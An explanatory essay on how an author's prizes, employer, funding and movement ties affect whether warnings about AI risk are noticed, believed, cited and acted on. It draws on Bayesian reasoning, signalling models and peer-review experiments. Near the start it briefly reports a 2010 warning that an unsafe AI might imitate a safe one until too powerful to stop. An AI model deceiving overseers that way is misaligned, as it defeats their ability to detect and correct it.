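# How author credibility, affiliation and reputation affect the reception of AI risk warnings

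## Who warns about AI risk, and what it means to be heard

An AI risk analysis is a paper, report, letter, book or scenario whose author argues that advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm, up to and including human extinction. Such warnings go back decades. Their reception, meaning whether people notice, believe, cite or act on them, has varied a great deal, often more than the arguments themselves. Part of that variation may come from the author's prizes, employer, funding and membership in a movement.

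For years, the argument that humans could lose control of AI circulated among a fairly small group. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) examined how to design an AI that would be benevolent towards humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, published it through the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) then put the case in a few pages. It described a danger that comes from indifference rather than the robot rebellions of science fiction, since a very capable AI could have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. It also warned that an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it became too powerful to stop, and that AI that improves itself might outpace any attempt to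 develop safeguards.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, was one of the few outside bodies to examine the institute closely. Much of its interview with the institute's staff (GiveWell, 2011) was about well-known supporters. The staff named the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor after spending several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal and finding no one. GiveWell's interviewer replied that a conversation with Tallinn might help to change GiveWell's view. A post on the GiveWell blog granted that AI carried enormous risks and called it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but did not rate the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012), GiveWell's co-founder counted the institute's lack of impressive endorsements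 against it. He reasoned that an organisation that made such large claims and argued them well should have won over more impressive people.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 both warned publicly that AI could endanger humanity. That May, they and many other well-known figures in the field signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists around the world covered it, and Bengio testified before the US Senate that summer. The Singularity Institute had published the same core worry thirteen years earlier.

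### Five kinds of voice

Prize-winning scientists bring a reputation earned in other work. Bengio's Turing Award, for example, had nothing to do with safety. Insiders work or have worked for a company that builds the most advanced AI models. Hinton left Google in 2023 and, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), attributed his departure to concern about the potentially devastating impacts of the company's AI. University researchers include Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping control of machines more capable than people. Nonprofit authors, such as Yudkowsky, work for research or advocacy groups outside universities and industry.

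Funders mostly speak through the people they pay. The largest example is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and became a major funder of work on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of its money. Karnofsky, the sceptic of 2012, later led it.

These groups overlap, which makes them hard to count. Hinton is both a prize-winner and a former insider, and a university professor may run a laboratory on a foundation's grant.

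Most people who issue these warnings work in or draw on AI safety, the research field concerned with preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control from advanced AI. The related field of AI ethics deals mainly with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The two fields are sometimes at odds. In June 2023, a month after Hinton announced his departure, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru publicly questioned how much serious attention worries about extinction deserve.

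More often, researchers in the two fields ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the fields, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, checking part of the scoring by hand. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Much of this must be ordinary specialisation, since a paper on adversarial attacks has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Outright rejection of the other field's framing was rare, but more common among the ethics papers (1.48%) than the safety papers (0.34%). So a warning about AI has at least two expert audiences, and an author's reputation that helps it with one may make no difference to the other, or even hurt it.

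Discussions of the motives behind these warnings also bring up effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it has long prioritised AI risk. Longtermism, which is popular among effective altruists, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists consider extinction especially terrible because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Many people worry about AI without being longtermists, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the belief that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism among the oversimplifications that spread when researchers in the two fields do not talk to each other. Still, EA ideas and Open Philanthropy money reached many of the same organisations. Outsiders may therefore treat a funder network,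 meaning the organisations and people who share a source of money, as a single voice. Some critics also see an ideology behind the warnings, for which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL.

### Credibility, status and association

Source credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker, so a speaker can be right, honest and well informed and still have very little of it. Psychologists usually divide it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) summarises the first as the impression that a source is able to make valid statements on a topic, and the second as the impression that the source is willing to pass on the correct information. The paper distinguishes both from the credibility of the channel, such as a newspaper or website, and of the message itself.

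Expertise and trustworthiness can conflict in warnings about AI. A company's chief scientist knows the technology as well as anyone, but the company may gain if the public thinks its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. A nonprofit author has no product to sell but may lack credentials and may depend on donors who want to hear about catastrophe. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviewed five decades of evidence and found that highly credible sources seem to persuade better overall, although under some conditions high credibility is a liability.

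Status bias is the narrower tendency to judge the same work more favourably because its author is eminent. The best-known account is the sociologist Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. One physicist recalled the irritation, before becoming known, of working out something obvious and then watching a famous man get the credit, and suspected that the error had gone the other way since the prize. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more.

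Merton also saw a use in this effect, because scientists cannot read everything. He proposed that a contribution becomes more visible when a high-ranking scientist introduces it. If that holds for AI risk, the warnings of 2023 would have reached more people than those of 2010 even with identical wording.

Laureates' recollections cannot show how big the effect is, because nobody held the quality of the work constant. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) came closer. It followed citations to articles that scientists had published before being appointed Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious American award in biomedicine, and compared them with a matched group. The articles stayed the same while their authors' standing rose. Citations increased after the appointment, but the boost was small and faded quickly. It was larger where readers had more reason to be unsure of an article's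 quality. Biomedical citations are very different from extinction warnings, but this last finding may carry over, because readers can check unusually little in an analysis of machines that do not exist yet.

Authors can also suffer an association penalty, a loss of credibility that comes from a link to a discredited person or movement, whatever the content of their work. Hussinger and Pellens measured this penalty in medical research in *Guilt by association*. They studied scientists who had no part in any wrongdoing but had earlier written papers with people the US Office of Research Integrity found guilty of misconduct between 1993 and 2008. After the findings, other scientists cited these coauthors 8–9% less often than a control group. Most of the coauthors could not have foreseen the scandal, which came after the collaboration. Hussinger and Pellens do not consider the reaction irrational,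 because nobody can check every earlier result personally. Scientists therefore use reputation as a shortcut, and ignore some sound work as a result.

Many people in AI safety feared this mechanism after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ruined its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist and donor.

### Noticed, believed, cited, acted on

"Heard" can mean four different things, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

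To be heard, a warning must first be noticed. Press mentions, downloads and polls that ask whether people have heard of a document measure this. Most writing goes unnoticed. Merton mentions a finding that any one chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals.

Measuring belief requires a survey, or better, a questionnaire before and after reading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts once and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This result is equally consistent with safety arguments persuading people who encounter them and with only worried people seeking them out.

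People can learn what a message says without believing it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured Yale students' opinions before and after they read identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students learned about the same number of facts either way, answering 84.0% of the quiz items correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. But opinion shifted towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was distrusted.

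Counting citations is the easiest way to measure how widely a warning is heard, but the count misleads in several ways. An author may cite a paper in order to attack it. Safety researchers publish a good deal in preprints and blog posts, which citation databases cover unevenly. Critics are even harder to find in these databases because, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they have mostly made their case in opinion pieces, blog posts and social media, and hardly any scholarly work develops their position rigorously. A citation count would therefore make the sceptics look fewer than they are.

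Action covers grants, signatures, career changes, company policy and law. Grants and laws leave public records, but it is seldom possible to tell which document persuaded the funder or the bill's drafter. Action can also come long after the other outcomes, or not at all. For example, GiveWell noticed the Singularity Institute and agreed that its subject mattered, but declined to recommend it.

Bengio has described the same gap in his own experience. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 blog post, he recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He was among the readers best qualified to judge the book. He understood its argument "intellectually" and thought it good that some people studied safety, but for about three years he carried on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

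### Why a single case cannot isolate the author

In real cases the author, the message and the moment change together, as they did between the 2010 paper and the 2023 statement. The authors were different, and the messages differed more than a summary suggests. Yudkowsky and colleagues spent much of their paper on a research programme and an invitation to collaborators. They doubted that a restrictive global treaty could be enforced, and they admitted that nobody could have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within a few decades. The 2023 signatories endorsed one sentence about priorities. By then, millions of people had talked to the kind of machine in question, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022.

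Bengio's own account of why he changed his mind emphasizes timing. A book by an eminent professor had not been enough, but ChatGPT and then GPT-4 led him to cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and his worry grew over the following months. However, people can't reliably tell what persuaded them, and Bengio writes that cognitive biases are probably still at work in his own thinking. In the same post, he credits Hinton, a peer of equal standing, with explaining well why human-level systems would soon become superhuman. Who was speaking may therefore have had a large effect on him or almost none. To find out which, a researcher would have to vary the speaker while keeping the message and the moment the same, as Hovland and Weiss did by swapping the names on identical articles.

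## When an author's identity is good evidence

Hovland and Weiss's students changed their opinions more when an article carried a name they trusted. This shows that names affect readers, but not that the students were wrong to rely on them. A student who could not check an article on atomic submarines had good reason to trust Oppenheimer more than *Pravda*, because Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and *Pravda* printed what suited the Soviet leadership. Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of testimony, which covers what people learn from what others tell them.

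Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer must know about a speaker before believing them. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think people may believe what they hear unless something counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the usual objections, which are that reductionism seems to forbid a traveller from trusting a stranger's directions and that non-reductionism seems to allow belief in any anonymous blogger.

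A reader of AI warnings does not have to settle this dispute. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has to choose between two apparent experts and has no opinion of their own to judge by. Trusting people by default does not help, because the experts contradict each other. The novice has to choose based on what they can find out about each expert.

### A warning as a piece of evidence

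Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a warning should make to a reader's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) includes a version that uses odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Applied to a warning, the rule is:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

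The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A person who warns of danger is a sort of test for it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real and then hears from one of three sources.

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader after a warning | Reader after silence |
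|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful scientist | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Habitual alarmist | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% | 5.3% |
| Employee who would pay dearly for speaking | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% | 5.5% |

The scientist's warning raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. The alarmist may be honest and detects real danger just as often as the scientist, but gives so many false alarms that a warning hardly changes the reader's estimate. The employee's warning is the most persuasive of the three, even though the employee misses half of all real dangers.

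The reader's initial estimate matters as much as the source. A reader who began at 0.1% would reach only about 1% after hearing from the employee, so two people can agree about a speaker and still disagree about the danger. This way of combining evidence also keeps the reader's own reasons. Some philosophers disagree with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Linda Zagzebski's principle that an authority's testimony replaces the hearer's other reasons. Jennifer Lackey objects that people would then be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who told them that women are inferior to men.

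A laboratory can measure a medical test's false positive rate by trying it on healthy people. Nobody can do this with warnings about AI, because there is only one world to observe and its outcome is still unknown. Much of the disagreement over whom to trust on AI is in effect about how likely a person would have been to say the same thing if there were nothing to fear.

Publicity makes that number harder to judge. If 100 eminent scientists each had a 5% chance of warning about a danger that does not exist, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would warn is over 99%. News that *some* eminent scientist is alarmed would then be almost no evidence of danger, although the same warning from a scientist whom the reader had picked in advance would be strong evidence. It would be more useful to know how many of the hundred are worried.

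### Speaking for and against one's interest

Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's own interests. It is convincing because few people would harm themselves for a claim they did not believe, which is also why a resignation over safety carries weight. American courts use similar reasoning when they make an exception to their general exclusion of hearsay for some statements by people who cannot testify. The Tenth Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, explained that the statement must be so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". When a statement offered in a criminal case exposes the speaker to prosecution, the rule, in the text reproduced by Indiana University, also calls for corroborating circumstances.

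The rule is about sincerity, and a sincere person can be wrong, so how much someone gave up to speak is good evidence of what they believe but weaker evidence of what is true. Suppose 20% of the employees in the example would come to fear a danger that did not exist and would speak up about it whatever they had to give up. The ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and their warning raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 22% instead of 53%.

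*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the opposite case, in which the expert gains by exaggerating. The expert knows the truth and the listener has to act on the expert's word, but the two want different things. Suppose the size of a danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to believe the true number, but the expert wants the listener to believe the true number plus 0.1.

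If the listener took reports at face value, the expert would add 0.1 to each. The listener would learn to subtract it, and the expert would then have a reason to add more. Precise reports therefore become worthless, but the expert can still credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. A listener who hears "below" settles on 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" settles on 0.65. If the true value is exactly 0.3, the expert wants the listener to believe 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either message serves the expert equally well. The expert prefers to say "below" when the true value is smaller than 0.3 and "above" when it is larger, so both messages are honest.

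With a bias of only 0.01, the expert could credibly distinguish seven levels of danger. With a bias of 0.25 or more, nothing the expert says carries any information. Sobel and Crawford proved that in such communication the expert always reveals only the range where the truth lies. They also proved that, under some further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the expert's and listener's preferences become more alike. Their model leaves out much of the AI case, though, because it assumes that the expert knows the truth and that the listener knows exactly how biased the expert is. No one knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and readers of AI warnings don't know exactly how biased the experts are.

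Real listeners seem to make some allowance for bias. Chung and Harbaugh tested a game in which an expert recommended one of two options to a person who could choose either or neither. The expert profited from both options. When the person knew that the expert favoured one, as a salesperson might for a higher commission, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and were more likely to choose neither.

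A known bias can even make an adviser more useful. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral one could not reveal. Something similar follows from the odds. If a campaigner would warn 99% of the time when a danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not, the warning is weak evidence. But if the campaigner says there is nothing to worry about, the reader's estimate of the danger should drop from 10% to about half a per cent, lower than after the careful scientist's silence.

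Bias alone is not a reason to stop listening to someone who knows more. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a like-minded but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the second adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first do better by dismissing the like-minded adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. The leader stops consulting the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

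### When several warnings count as one

If two careful scientists warn independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each ratio is three, the combined ratio is nine, which moves a reader from odds of 1 to 9 (10%) to 9 to 9 (50%). A third such scientist would bring the reader to 75%. By the same calculation, an open letter with a few dozen signatures would make the reader nearly certain if each signatory had judged the risk independently.

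The evidence from several signatories doesn't simply add up, because they have usually talked to each other. Goldman measures the second person's contribution as the chance of their agreeing with the first if the claim is true, divided by the chance of their agreeing if it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees either way, so the ratio is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who repeats the guru's opinion only 40% of the time also adds nothing, as long as the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If the second scientist in the example would echo the first 95% of the time when the danger is real and 90% when it is not, the two together bring the reader's estimate of the probability of danger to 26%, barely more than one alone would.

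A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person had some chance of noticing an error the first one missed. They may have reached the same conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or they may have checked the first person's reasons and found no flaws. Bengio credits Hinton with part of the argument, so their warnings are not fully independent. But Bengio is well able to spot a flaw in Hinton's technical reasoning, so Bengio's agreement still adds some evidence.

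The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that readers could assume experts form their views independently until they learn otherwise, and so count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from a common third party, and that novices have reason to suspect this. A smaller group whose members think for themselves can outweigh a larger one. In Goldman's example, if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary ones, that would not be a good reason to believe them, because creationists depend more heavily on a few opinion leaders.

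### Whether a good argument makes its author irrelevant

The points above apply to warnings given without reasons, but most AI risk analyses do give reasons. Yudkowsky has argued that a reader who fully understands the reasons can more or less ignore who gave them. In probability terms, argument "screens off" authority. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and, while it runs, leaves the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

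Authority, on this view, is like the night. A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and these arguments tend to persuade experts, so an expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist somewhere. A reader who has the arguments no longer needs the sign:

P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof of the 1982 paper's first theorem. They gave a counterexample and a corrected proof, and the theorem still holds. A reader who can follow the counterexample doesn't need to know who Kono and Kandori are. But the faulty proof had been in print for 39 years, and presumably most of the economists who used the theorem in that time had taken the proof on trust.

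Yudkowsky's claim holds only for readers who can follow the technical argument. Others still have to judge the speaker. Yudkowsky also grants that authority always keeps some weight, since a real expert is more likely to know of counterevidence, and since judging a step may take decades of experience. I would add that checking every step of an argument does not show even a capable reader what its author left out.

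AI risk analyses usually mix steps that an outsider can check with steps they can't. In the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, for example, any careful reader can follow the point that indifference alone could make a very capable machine dangerous. Whether real training methods would produce such a machine is a question for specialists, who disagree. The author's identity should count for little on the first point and a good deal on the second.

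Goldman suggests several ways for readers to judge expertise when they cannot check the claims themselves. If one side in a debate answers every objection and the other does not, that is some evidence that the first side has greater expertise, though a practised debater can look better informed than a real expert. Readers can also look at credentials, which amount to the approval of other experts. A track record may be the best evidence, because non-experts can sometimes check it. For example, few people today can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right.

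Track records are hard to use for AI risk, because by the time anyone could confirm a prediction of extinction, it would be too late to matter. Readers have to judge a person by smaller predictions, and grading those can take expertise too. For example, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines Yudkowsky's earlier views, including his expectation of a very fast "take-off" from modest to overwhelming machine intelligence. After reading the comments and learning of a more favourable interpretation of one case, the writer wanted to qualify or drop it.

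### "They profit from hype"

Goldman thinks it is reasonable to trust an expert less on evidence of bias, although philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of its source. He cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of the more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap, but knowing that a company paid for a favourable study is still relevant to judging it.

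It is fair to give less weight to a warning from an unreliable source, but it is a fallacy to treat the source's unreliability as evidence against the danger. If AI executives would talk about catastrophe whether or not they saw any danger, because it makes their products sound powerful, then they resemble the habitual alarmist. Their warning should raise a reader's estimate of the danger from 10% to 11%, where a careful scientist's would have raised it to 25%. It should not lower the estimate to 2%, because even a worthless warning would leave it at 10%.

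A warning is evidence against a danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. A company might conceivably keep quiet about hazards that could expose it to lawsuits while advertising ones it thought were fanciful. If it would warn 30% of the time about a real danger and 60% of the time about an unreal one, its warning should halve the odds that the danger is real, lowering a reader's estimate from 10% to about 5%. But accusing a company of this is much stronger than saying it wants publicity, and it requires separate evidence.

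It is also unclear whether warning of catastrophe serves the companies' interests. It may impress investors, but it may also bring regulation and public hostility. An executive's warning could therefore be either advertising or testimony against interest, and depending on which it is, the reader's estimate should end up anywhere between 11% and 53%. Readers who discount a company's warnings because of its interests should also discount its reassurances, which have a more obvious commercial use. The discount does not apply to the same claim from people with nothing to sell, some of whom made it long before chatbots were a business.

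### "They belong to a movement"

This complaint is mostly that effective altruists' views on AI are not independent. If they took those views from the same few writers, or from a shared funder, then agreement among a hundred of them is little more evidence than the opinion of one, though that one opinion still counts.

How much to discount agreement within the movement depends on whether people joined because the argument had convinced them or came to believe it because they had joined. Those who joined to fight malaria and later absorbed their friends' opinions about AI do little more than reflect those opinions. Those who weighed the argument as outsiders, and might have rejected it, add some evidence of their own, even if they now all attend the same conferences. Karnofsky was a sceptic before he led a major funder of the field, so his agreement was at least not automatic.

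A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman mentions researchers who habitually overstate their findings to outsiders because their funding depends on it. He warns that novices will have trouble detecting this, or judging the accusation when researchers in a rival field make it. AI safety researchers could be doing this, and so could their critics in other fields that compete for the same attention and money.

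The complaint becomes the genetic fallacy when it replaces an objection to an argument the reader can check. It also goes wrong when critics apply it to anyone who agrees with the movement. A computer scientist who reached the same conclusion without the movement's money, friends or reading list is an independent source, and the movement's enthusiasm for the conclusion does not weaken that scientist's testimony.

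## Experiments that change the author and keep the message

Goldman's novice relies on who is speaking because they can't judge the argument themselves. A peer reviewer has the whole paper and usually the training to judge it, so an author's identity should matter least in peer review. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two of them had written together: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so affiliation gave neither an advantage.

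The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some journals show reviewers only the corresponding author, who deals with the editor. The experimenters followed this custom so that they could truthfully show either author's name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers could not find its authors by searching for the title.

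Of the five groups, one saw Smith's name in both the invitation and the manuscript, and another saw Inoua's in both. The other three received an invitation with no name, then a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. In total, 821 people agreed to review. The experimenters told them that their reviews would be part of a study, but not what the study was about, and 534 sent in a report.

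The three groups that received the anonymous invitation give the fairest comparison, because these reviewers agreed to review the paper before they knew who wrote it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Twenty-one reviewers wanted to accept Smith's paper as it stood. Two wanted to accept the anonymous one, and two wanted to accept Inoua's.

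Reviewers also answered six routine questions, such as whether the information was new and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six. A reviewer might reasonably trust a laureate about what a paper leaves out, such as how carefully the authors checked their calculations, but judging a table doesn't require that trust. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good general impression influences people's judgement of the details. They doubt that friendship or flattery explains much, since few of the reviewers would have known Smith personally and the reports were anonymous.

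Among people who responded, more also agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith (38.5%) than when it named nobody (30.7%) or Inoua (28.5%). The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. However, people who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it less harshly than those who learned this later. When reviewers knew the name before agreeing, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. Something similar may have happened with early writing on AI risk, since the people who sought out little-known authors were probably readier than most to like their work.

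The experiment used one paper, one journal and one pair of names. The names may also have suggested different ethnic origins, so obscurity may not explain the whole gap between Inoua and the anonymous version.

### Many papers and many authors

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, gave up that tight control to study the real submissions to a whole conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewing committee into two halves. One half saw authors' names and employers (single-blind review), and the other did not (double-blind review). Each paper went to two reviewers from each half.

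Seeing the names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would favour a paper by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. If a reviewer who could not see the names had a 50% chance of recommending a paper, seeing a famous author's name would raise that to about 62%, and seeing a top company's name would raise it to about 68%. Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" recommendation by about 3.2 compared with no name. The two outcomes are not identical, but a Nobel prize presumably influences reviewers more than ordinary fame does.

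As with Smith's invitations, authors' names affected what people chose to read. Committee members bid for the papers they wanted to review before the conference assigned any. Members who saw names bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred papers from top institutions.

That bidding also weakens the main result. Reviewers who could see the authors' names may have bid for a paper out of interest in the author, and blind reviewers out of interest in the title, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they knew who wrote the paper. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment of papers to reviewers was not random. Other researchers have since shown that the study's statistical test can indicate a bias where none exists.

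Earlier experiments mostly point in the same direction, though less clearly. Tomkins and colleagues recount the best known, in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names and unimpressive, made-up institutions. The journals spotted three, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. The changed names and institutions may not explain the rejections, because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and reviewers disagree a great deal. When a large machine learning conference had two committees review some of the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers the first had chosen.

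In a better comparison, Okike and colleagues invented a paper and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The 119 reviewers who finished were significantly more favourable if they saw the names. Blank assigned 1,498 economics papers at random to named or anonymous review. She found no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those at middling ones did better when reviewers knew who they were. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of this research, describes such biases as highly sensitive to context. Prestige often helps an author with expert readers, but Smith's margin is probably near the upper end of its effect.

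### Readers who are not reviewers

In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the named source made the most difference for the article on atomic submarines. Beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. Opinion moved towards the article in a net 36% of cases when it carried Oppenheimer's name, and there was no net movement when it carried *Pravda*'s. But the article on whether television would close cinemas moved opinion slightly more under the name of a gossip columnist whom few students trusted than under *Fortune* magazine's. Each of these results comes from only about 30 students.

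Four weeks later, the overall difference in agreement between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared. Since just after the reading, agreement with trusted sources had fallen by about 11 percentage points, and agreement with distrusted ones had risen by about 7, a rise known as the sleeper effect. The students had forgotten the facts at about the same rate whatever the source. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust had kept the students from accepting what they had learned, and that this resistance faded faster than their memory of the content. This could happen even if the students still remembered where the article came from, as long as they no longer thought of the source when they thought about the subject.

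If warnings about AI worked this way, a poor reputation would delay an author's influence without destroying it. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people closely associate a speaker with a position, and many people who follow the AI debate probably remember the argument that AI could cause human extinction as Yudkowsky's or Musk's. The main analysis also covered only 61 students, all of whom had to read the articles, whereas most people can ignore a warning from someone they distrust.

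More recent experiments on technology and public policy have found much smaller effects, or none. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. The texts presented AI either as a way to save energy or as a heavy consumer of it, and cited either a scientist or a news outlet as the source. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The positive message raised the rating by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and by 20.7 when attributed to a news outlet. The negative message lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively.

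In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the content of the text had a very large effect, while the messenger had almost no effect. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger made a significant difference only to people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, which could easily be chance. They also cite an experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues, in which varying the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference either. However, the journalist in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so participants were in effect comparing a scientist with someone quoting a scientist.

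Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had generated it, some that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest got no information about the author. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those told who the author was, 92% believed it, yet the label made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved. Support rose by an estimated 1.04 points more with the human label than with the AI label. The data are compatible with anything from 2.89 points more to 0.80 points less, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains plausible.

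Ordinary readers, as well as experts, can be influenced by who the author is, as Hovland and Weiss's students were. Much of the difference between the studies' results may come from how far apart the sources were. Trust in Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed by more than 90 percentage points, and Smith had over a thousand times as many citations as Inoua. Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, called both the human and the machine an expert. Their participants might have reacted quite differently to an author they considered a fool or a liar.

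Reviewers also get more information from a name. An economist who sees "Vernon L. Smith" may remember decades of work, while a member of the public who reads "a scientist" learns only a job title. A reviewer has to judge a piece of work, and the author's reputation can sway that judgment when the reviewer is unsure. Participants in the persuasion studies instead gave their opinion of a policy or a technology, often one they had hardly considered before, so a page of new facts could easily change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues picked little-discussed policies for that reason, and they point out that people's ratings of a political message do not necessarily match how much it persuades them.

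For AI risk, this suggests that a Turing Award influences an editor, an official or another computer scientist more than someone who has never heard of the prize. That person may still see a warning because of the award, if it led an editor to print it.

### Tests with warnings about AI

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It covers tests of a script that argued for safety rules on AI. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to show which passages they like. Engagious, a research firm, held two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

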